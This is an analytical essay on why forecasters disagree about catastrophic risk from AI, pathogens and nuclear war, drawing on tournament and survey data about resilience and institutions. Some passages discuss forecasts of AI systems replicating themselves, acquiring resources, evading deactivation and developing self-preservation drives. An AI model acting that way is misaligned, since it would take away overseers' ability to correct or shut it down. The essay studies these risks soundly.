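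### How often would a catastrophe end in extinction?

Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of x. The figures below, from Hadshar and Clancy, are for 2100. The experts are AI specialists in the first row and biosecurity specialists in the two pathogen rows.

| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Share | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Share |
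|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Natural pathogen | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 11% | 20% | 6% | 30% |

The experts' share is higher in every row, as one would expect if they have less faith in humanity's ability to survive. But their share is about 1.4 times the superforecasters' for AI and more than 20 times for engineered pathogens, and a single belief about resilience should have raised both by about the same ratio. The fact that a share can't exceed 100% doesn't explain the small ratio for AI, because the experts' share there is only 25%.

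One possible reason is that people's chances of surviving depend on the kind of catastrophe. A pandemic would have to reach isolated peoples and submarine crews to wipe out humanity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place AI systems that deliberately kill people in a separate class, because such a system could anticipate survivors' plans and pursue them. Forecasters who expect people on remote islands to survive a virus may not expect them to survive an AI system like this. Superforecasters and AI specialists could therefore agree fairly closely on what would follow an AI catastrophe while disagreeing about how likely one is.

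For engineered pathogens, most of the disagreement is about how likely a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity is to go on to cause extinction. Experts' forecasts are 2.6 times the superforecasters' for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, 4.7 times for one that kills 10%, and 100 times for extinction. The final jump could reflect beliefs about the hazard as well as about resilience, because someone who expects terrorists to design a virus specifically to kill everyone will also expect a large share of the pandemics that kill 10% to end in extinction. The 1% question came from the main tournament and the other two from a shorter survey afterwards, so people may have answered them with different amounts of care.

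Forecasts about natural pathogens don't depend on beliefs about malicious design. Before the tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave a median of 1% for a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, but the experts' median for extinction was 0.1% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%. If people had worked out their answers in stages, the two groups would have agreed on the chance of a catastrophe but differed tenfold on the chance that it would lead to extinction. This is about the clearest sign in these figures of a disagreement over resilience, though it rests on two very small numbers, and the ratio had fallen to about six by the end of the tournament.

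All these shares come from dividing one median by another, and the median participant on extinction may not be the median participant on catastrophe. Each participant's own share would be better evidence. If the same people gave high shares for AI, pathogens and nuclear war, they would probably have a general belief about survival.

### Where the model could mislead

The example gave Maria the same failure chance for every danger, but few people think that all institutions are equally good. Governments have had decades to build hotlines and treaties around nuclear weapons, and much less time to work out how to oversee advanced AI. If everyone agrees about that difference, it goes into the risk averages and doesn't weaken the correlation. But people also disagree about which institutions to trust. A forecaster who trusts generals but not technology companies will give a low probability for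 nuclear war and a high one for an AI catastrophe, and another forecaster may do the reverse. Such differences add to the remainder and weaken the correlation.

The shared belief may also matter more for some dangers than for others. An epidemic grows in many steps, so health services get repeated chances to intervene, while a few people can start a nuclear war that does most of its damage before anyone can respond. If the belief affects the logarithm of the nuclear forecast half as much as that of the AI forecast, and the variances are otherwise equal, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Forecasts of two dangers can therefore be only modestly correlated even when forecasters hold the worldview strongly.

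The stages may also not be independent. Multiplying their probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it is easy to multiply overall averages instead. Suppose that half of all laboratory leaks are mild, with a 20% chance of escaping control and then a 5% chance of growing into a catastrophe. The other half are severe, with chances of 80% and 35%. The averages are 50% and 20%, the same as Maria's numbers, and their product is 10%. But leaks that escape control are mostly severe, so the true chance that a leak becomes a catastrophe is 14.5%. Maria's pathogen forecast should then be 5.8% rather than 4%. Two people could agree on both averages and still reach different forecasts because they disagree about how often the leaks that are likely to escape control are also likely to grow into catastrophes.

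Measures against one stage can affect another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment. Their formula leaves out these interactions and those between dangers, though they warn that one disaster can disable the defences against the next. The deadliest accident in aviation, for example, happened when two planes collided on a runway crowded with flights diverted by a terrorist attack at another airport.

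The separation between hazards and institutions is probably the weakest part of the model. Regulation can prevent a hazard from arising, for instance by banning a dangerous line of research, so someone who distrusts regulators would give a higher h as well as a higher f. When Maria puts the AI hazard at 0.9 and Tom puts it at 0.3, Maria may expect the technology to improve faster than Tom does, or she may doubt that any government would stop a company from building a dangerous system. Either belief would raise her AI forecast by the same amount, though only the first is about AI itself and the second is about regulation.

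## How much of the disagreement is about AI itself?

A forecast of AI catastrophe doesn't show how much of it comes from beliefs about the technology and how much from beliefs about institutions. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) followed the XPT with a project on AI alone that focused on people's reasons. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

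### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom FRI expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. FRI found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

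Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's position before the pair looked for evidence that might divide them. The sceptics read background essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

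The table gives their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group finished with almost the same forecast, but the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of about 167. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

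Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of this. In a survey at the end, members of each group named the best arguments on both sides, and their versions of the other side's case mostly matched what the other side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, which was that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

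The omission matters because the sceptics' first argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If an outcome depends on five steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. The risk is therefore about 33% if all five steps are needed for disaster, but about 67% if all five are needed to stay safe. Two people could be equally sure about every step and still disagree about the risk, because one lists the steps to disaster and the other lists the steps to safety.

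### Evidence that could arrive by 2030

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, by which Rosenberg and colleagues mean questions that will be answered by about 2030 and whose answers could change someone's forecast for 2100 a lot. An event that almost certainly won't happen makes a poor crux, even if it would change the forecast dramatically, because each possible change is weighted by its probability.

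In one of their examples, a forecaster, Alice, puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two forecasts average to her original 20%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent. This question would be about as informative for her as the highest-ranked cruxes were for the concerned group.

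FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The best question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

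The forecasts of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrate how FRI measured the narrowing. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%.

| | Chance that testers find the abilities | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

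They are 22.7 percentage points apart now. If the testers find these abilities, the gap will grow to about 30.3 points, and if they don't, it will shrink to 19.2. Averaging Blake's and Yael's odds gives a 22% chance that the testers find them, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

That is about one point, or 5%, less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues' own logarithmic measure gives 5.35%. Nearly all of the expected reduction comes from the possibility that the testers find nothing, which would reassure Yael a little.

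The 5% is easy to overinterpret. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because otherwise her average future forecast would exceed 0.1%. No crux can therefore be expected to change a forecast that low by much. The period to 2030 is also less than a tenth of the time to 2100. The groups gave very different forecasts for many events before 2030, but learning how any one of them turned out would settle little of their disagreement about 2100, because they could still disagree about AI in the 2050s.

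The groups also trusted different people. If by 2030 three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had halved their own risk estimates, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change in that case, but it would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster's reached 5%.

### Which long-run disagreements are about AI?

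Rosenberg and colleagues name four long-run disagreements that help explain the gap. Two are clearly about AI, and the other two are about resilience and institutions. These more general beliefs could also affect forecasts of wars and pandemics.

| Disagreement | Belief it mainly reflects | Likely effect on nuclear and pandemic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| How long until AI far surpasses people in every relevant field | AI | Only as far as AI would make those disasters more likely |
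| How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction | AI | Little |
| Whether killing every living person would stay difficult for an advanced AI | Resilience | Some, if survival depends on the same defences |
| How well society will respond to dangers from advanced AI | Institutions | Large, if the forecaster judges other institutions alike |

On the first disagreement, the groups were closer than their forecasts of catastrophe suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many less common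 tasks would still need people.

The sceptics were also worried about the longer term. FRI asked about three bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. That suggests the groups disagree largely about when AI will become dangerous. However, the question both extended the deadline and broadened the list of disasters, so the answers don't show how much of the agreement came from the extra nine centuries.

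The third disagreement, about killing everyone, can be roughly estimated. FRI asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe. Dividing the final forecasts of existential catastrophe by these figures suggests that the concerned group expected about 63% of such disasters to become existential, while the sceptics expected only 12%. That difference makes up about a third of the whole gap on a logarithmic scale, so most of the disagreement was evidently about whether AI would kill billions of people at all. This estimate is crude because an existential catastrophe could also take longer than five years.

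Public arguments about AI contain a similar mixture. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include AI researchers and heads of technology companies. They used several large language models to break each argument into premises and sort these into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. The September 2026 version includes 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the premises on which they contradicted each other.

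The table covers root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the same two arguments. If people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they used it, the two columns would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
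| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers therefore disagreed mostly about what AI will do and how, and much less about present facts or about what would be good. But a claim about cause and effect can concern either AI or society. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic, argued on the podcast that catastrophic risks were manageable, partly on the grounds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. Anyone who believes that has a reason to worry less about engineered viruses as well. In a separate episode, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled permanently, in effect replied that extinction leaves no second chance to develop a countermeasure.

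Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. This argument is more specific to AI. On the other side, ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Some optimists added that because people design AI, it lacks the dangerous drives that animals evolved. Koçak and colleagues sum up the debate as "design versus emergence", meaning whether AI is an artefact that its makers can anticipate and control or a process they cannot fully foresee. An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* described the debate more generally, as a disagreement about how limited human rationality is, which would matter for many technologies.

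Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and they may argue differently in public than they reason in private. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection also relied on at least one unstated premise that the models filled in. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

Newer forecasts suggest that people disagree less about whether AI will cause serious harm than about how far the harm will spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public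 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a much lower chance than experts did, but here their median was slightly higher. The panels and years differ, but it seems a superforecaster can expect AI to do serious damage and still expect people to contain it.

### Is the difference in outlook general?

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that seemed to go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought human extinction within a few decades was unlikely. The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans spread. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said there was significant evidence for such differences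 in worldview, as well as for different long-run expectations about AI.

Only some of these beliefs would apply to other dangers. The assumption of slow change would, but the comparison with large mammals would not, because neither a missile nor a virus is a more intelligent species. Trust in long arguments might raise forecasts of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone more than forecasts of nuclear war, because no such pandemic has happened, while nuclear weapons exist and have been used on two cities. Whether people break disaster or safety into steps could affect forecasts of more of these dangers. For example, a forecaster who lists the mistakes that would have to occur for a nuclear war to start may give it a lower probability than one who lists all the crises that would have to end well to avoid war until 2100.

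Another commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to calling the groups' different trust in theoretical arguments a difference in worldview. The commenter argued that relying on long theoretical arguments is a general way of thinking if the concerned group does it for most questions, but may be special pleading for an idea its members are attached to if they do it only for AI. A second commenter suggested an innocent explanation. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, so people who expect a break with the past have to give a longer argument, whatever their usual habits. The first commenter agreed that this was probably the reason but thought the problem remained, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

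The objection is a good one, and the project can't answer it because nearly all its questions were about AI. FRI lists as open questions whether the groups would differ in the same way in other debates and whether personality plays a part. To find out, someone would have to give the same 22 people a long theoretical argument about, say, an engineered pandemic and see who found it convincing.

A larger survey of AI experts has the same problem. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) Most of those he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

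The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls worldviews. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. Field's diagram of the clusters links two answers only if their correlation was at least 0.25, a fairly low threshold.

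Worried experts also knew more of the vocabulary of AI safety. Of the experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources) and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead people to read more about AI safety. And the sceptics in FRI's collaboration remained sceptical after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject and learning to summarise the arguments well.

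The survey has other weaknesses. The response rate was about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The average ratings for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from seven people. More importantly for this question, all nine statements were about AI. Field's clusters show that certain opinions about AI tend to go together, but a person could hold every opinion in either cluster without any particular view of pandemics.

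### Do worried people expect governments to do nothing?

The concerned group often forecast more new rules than the sceptics did. Its members should have forecast fewer if they simply expected less of governments. In 2023, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment, while the median sceptic gave 10%. The concerned group also thought an international AI safety body with American and Chinese members was more likely (25% against 15%). But the sceptics gave the higher forecast on a separate question about AI regulation (50% against 36%).

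One explanation is that people who expect AI to become dangerous soon also expect governments to notice the danger. Neither median forecaster would have changed their forecast of catastrophe if they had learned that the United States had adopted a testing requirement. A forecaster can be confident that governments will adopt rules and still doubt that the rules will work well enough.

Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the response of governments and the public in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, said they had hardly considered society's response in their original forecast. So opinions about institutions can change an AI forecast considerably. It isn't clear that this would extend to the participants' nuclear forecasts, since they were encouraged by progress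 on AI policy.

By 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster on LEAP both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, American, British or EU authorities would block or limit an AI system's first public release because of safety concerns. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Those who expected a restriction early pointed out that the AI company Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also cited powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a restriction later thought that such voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models,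 Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

### How far does a belief about AI spread to other dangers?

Disagreement about AI makes forecasts of different risks correlate only if it also changes people's forecasts of other disasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. In the ninth wave, FRI controlled for one part of this disagreement by asking everyone to assume the same rate of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

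| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | about 67% |

A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The AI forecast for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, so two people could disagree widely just because they expect different speeds. But even when forecasters assumed the same speed, they disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, and some expected earlier, smaller disasters to prompt protective rules. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress was dangerous because it left policy and society less time to adapt. The effect of speed on a person's forecast therefore depends partly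 on how quickly they think institutions can respond.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of the other risks. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the AI forecast was 2% and AI's share of the total risk was 30%, which implies a total of about 6.7% and leaves about 4.7% for everything else. The AI forecast is therefore five times as high with rapid progress, while the remainder is nearly the same. The calculation mixes medians that may come from different people, but it gives no sign that expecting rapid progress makes experts much more worried about disasters that they don't attribute to AI.

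However, it matters which catastrophes forecasters attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. Suppose that half of the AI risk in the table would come from engineered pathogens, and that pathogens made without AI add another 1%. Someone who counted all these pandemics in a separate pathogen forecast would put it at 2% with slow progress and 6% with rapid progress. Beliefs about AI could then produce a sizeable correlation between AI and pathogen forecasts. AI could also lead to nuclear war, but it could not cause an asteroid impact, and the third of XPT forecasters most worried about AI gave much higher forecasts for that too.

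FRI calculated AI's share of the risk separately for each respondent, but its summary gives no correlations between individuals' forecasts. Forecasts of AI catastrophe and of catastrophe from any cause would be correlated partly because the total includes AI. A better test would subtract each person's AI forecast from their total and compare the remainder with the AI forecast. If these were still correlated when everyone assumed rapid AI progress, disagreement about the speed of progress could not be the reason.

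A few questions in the 2023 collaboration hint at how much of the disagreement is about AI. The median concerned participant gave an 11.5% chance of a declared war lasting at least a year between two of the United States, China, Russia and the EU by 2030. The median sceptic gave 2%, lower by a factor of almost six. If general pessimism raised the concerned group's AI forecasts by the same factor, beliefs about AI would still have to account for a further factor of about 29 to produce the 167-fold gap between the two groups. That is two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The medians on a question about China and Taiwan were much closer, at 30% and 25%. If pessimism raised AI forecasts by only that much, beliefs about AI would account for nearly all of the gap.

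The two-thirds figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from ten-minute forecasts by people FRI chose for their disagreement about AI. It suggests that most of the gap between the people most and least worried about AI comes from their beliefs about AI itself. Those beliefs are a much weaker explanation for why the same people also differ almost sixfold in their forecasts of a great-power war, unless the concerned group expects competition over AI to help start one.

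## Do forecasters differ on what policy can prevent and how much society can survive?

Two people may differ sixfold about the chance of a great-power war because one trusts governments to prevent it and the other doesn't, but their forecasts alone can't show that this is the reason. To test it directly, researchers would have to ask the same people to forecast several catastrophes and, separately, to judge how well institutions prevent disasters and how well society survives them. They could then measure how far these two beliefs explain the correlation between the forecasts.

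To explain why the forecasts rise and fall together, these beliefs would have to be closely related to them. Suppose AI and nuclear forecasts correlate at 0.5 across people, and each correlates at −0.7 with a measure of trust in institutions. Trust alone would produce a correlation of (−0.7) × (−0.7), or 0.49, nearly all of the 0.5. If each forecast correlated with trust at only −0.3, trust would produce 0.09, and something else would have to explain the rest.

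The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran part of such a test in 2024 by asking people for a nuclear forecast and for their opinion of the main safeguard against nuclear war. The survey covers only one danger, but it shows whether people who distrust a safeguard expect more disasters.

### Do people who doubt deterrence expect nuclear war?

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. To find experts who disagreed with one another, they asked prospective participants to nominate two people who shared their views and two who didn't. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths within five years, about an eightieth of the XPT's threshold. The median expert gave a 5% chance of one by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

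Participants also chose among three statements about nuclear deterrence. One was that deterrence is inherently fragile, because irrational leaders or chance events could easily break it. Another was that it can be robust if states communicate clearly and keep tight control over their weapons. The middle position was that deterrence could work, but today's communication and command systems are too fallible to make it safe.

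Experts who called deterrence fragile gave a median forecast of 3%, and those who called it robust gave 2%. Superforecasters who called it fragile gave 1.02%, and those who called it robust gave 1.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Similar proportions of experts and superforecasters also held each view, so their opinions of deterrence can't explain the fivefold gap between their forecasts.

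This comparison leaves out the experts who chose the middle statement. The median for all the experts was 5%, and the other two groups' medians were below that, so the middle group's median must have been about 5% or higher. The middle group thought deterrence could work in principle but doubted the systems that governments run. Their view is closer to a belief about regulatory effectiveness than the views in the other two statements, so distrust of institutions may matter more than the test suggests.

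### Would better policies bring the forecasts together?

Conditional forecasts are another way to look for disagreement about regulation. In the earlier example, Maria expects institutions to fail half the time and Tom expects them to fail a fifth of the time. If both think a new policy would reduce failures to one in ten, her forecasts fall by 80% and his by half, which narrows the gap between them from tenfold to fourfold. People who differ mainly about how well today's institutions work should move closer together when they assume the same good policies, and the more worried person should expect the larger improvement.

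Williams and colleagues tried this with six nuclear policies. They told participants to count only each policy's own effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states. They also asked how likely each policy was to be adopted after a decision made within three years. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
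|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Reviews in which each state looks for ways its weapons could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint risk assessment and a ban on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
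| End of the US president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty to stop making fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

Experts expected each of the six policies to cut risk by 1.7 to about 3 times as much as superforecasters did, yet the two groups nearly agreed about the effect of the whole package. If the policies worked independently, the experts' separate estimates would combine to a cut of about 65% and the superforecasters' to about 36%. The experts may have expected the policies' effects to overlap, or people may have answered the question about the package less carefully.

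With all six policies in place, the median expert's forecast would fall to 2.5% and the median superforecaster's to 0.58%. The experts' forecast would then be 4.3 times the superforecasters', down from five times without the policies. On a logarithmic scale, about nine-tenths of the disagreement would remain. The forecasts move closer together, as Maria and Tom's did, but only slightly.

Six fairly modest measures are a limited test of faith in institutions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaned towards restraint, although some experts think larger or stronger arsenals would make war less likely. Someone who trusts deterrence might see little value in a fissile material treaty and still have great confidence in nuclear policy.

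Individual experts also disagreed more than the medians show. A quarter of them thought the package would cut the risk by at least 80%, and another quarter expected a cut of no more than 31%. More experienced experts tended to expect less from the policies, but their forecasts of nuclear catastrophe did not differ significantly from those of less experienced experts. In this group, greater scepticism about policy did not necessarily come with greater worry about nuclear war.

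### A policy has to work and be adopted

Someone can think a policy would work very well and still get little comfort from it, because governments may never adopt it. The reduction in risk that a person expects is roughly

chance of adoption × cut in risk if adopted

A forecaster who thinks a treaty would halve the risk, but gives it a 10% chance of being adopted, expects it to reduce the risk by 5%. Another who thinks the treaty would reduce the risk by only 10%, but is sure governments will adopt it, expects a 10% reduction. The second forecaster thinks the treaty would be less effective if adopted, but has more confidence in regulation overall.

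The nuclear experts were at least as optimistic as the superforecasters on both points. For the crisis network, their medians imply an expected cut of 15% × 25%, or about 3.8%, compared with 10% × 15%, or 1.5%, for the superforecasters. The group more worried about nuclear war therefore expected more from policy, much as the people most worried about AI often forecast more new rules. Neither group thought funding would be enough to overcome the political obstacles. If a nonprofit spent $500 million promoting the network, the median expert would give it a 25% chance, and the median superforecaster 18%.

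These differences are far too small to explain the gap in forecasts of catastrophe. If the median expert became certain that no one would build the crisis network, the forecast would rise only from 5% to about 5.2%.

Participants also disagreed about how much institutions improve in response to bad news. Williams and colleagues asked how participants would change their forecasts if a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030. About half of the experts and 60% of the superforecasters would raise their forecasts. But about 15% of participants would lower theirs, because they thought the accident would prompt governments to act.

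### Can safeguards stop an AI-assisted epidemic?

Experts were more optimistic about policy when FRI asked about biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help people cause an epidemic. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a possible human-caused epidemic in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill more than 100,000 people.

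In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their most advanced models proprietary and prevented users from bypassing the models' safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would thus remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added. The paper reports that superforecasters reacted similarly to the AI scenarios and that both groups thought safeguards could reduce the risk substantially.

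So experts can worry about a danger and still think regulation would largely contain it. Whether that lowers their overall forecast depends on whether they expect governments and companies to act. Bridget Williams, the first author of both policy studies, raises this problem in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The XPT asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so participants had to make their own assumptions about future policy. Someone who expects dangerous technology and strict screening could give the same number as someone who expects harmless technology and no screening.

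People also may not change their minds in the way their conditional forecasts imply. The median expert said that the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the new definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Some may not have heard about o3's result, or may have doubted that a written test is good evidence of how AI would affect work in a laboratory.

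Parry and colleagues then showed their respondents the results of a laboratory study. A nonprofit, Active Site, had randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, either with LLMs or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the three main tasks. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

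Their forecasts also moved closer together, which hardly happened in four months of the XPT. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so it isn't clear which caused this. Before the results came out, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. People who predicted the results well gave only slightly lower forecasts than everyone else, so different opinions about what novices can do in a laboratory explained little of that initial disagreement.

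### How far would medicine hold back a pandemic?

XPT participants discussed resilience more directly in their arguments about pandemics. Teams often started from the historical rate of pandemics that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. They most commonly estimated this rate at 0.3% to 0.35% per year, which would give a 20% to 24% chance of another such pandemic by 2100. But the tournament's final medians for natural pathogens were 8.14% for experts and 3.62% for superforecasters. If both groups started from the historical rate, the experts divided the resulting risk by nearly three and the superforecasters by about six.

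Williams lists several forms of resilience that teams gave as reasons to expect fewer deaths than in the past. Antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance have improved, people are healthier, and faster vaccine development should stop slow-spreading diseases before they kill so many. One team argued instead that many of the worst epidemics struck when an existing disease reached people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that in a connected world only a new human disease could now kill on that scale. But teams also pointed out that travel spreads infections faster and that ageing populations are more vulnerable.

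Several forecasters thought it would be easier to make a dangerous engineered pathogen than to defend against one. Others doubted that anyone would want to use a weapon that can't be aimed. Yet experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, and the experts expected fewer international health emergencies. But the experts gave higher forecasts of mass death than the superforecasters did, particularly from engineered pathogens.

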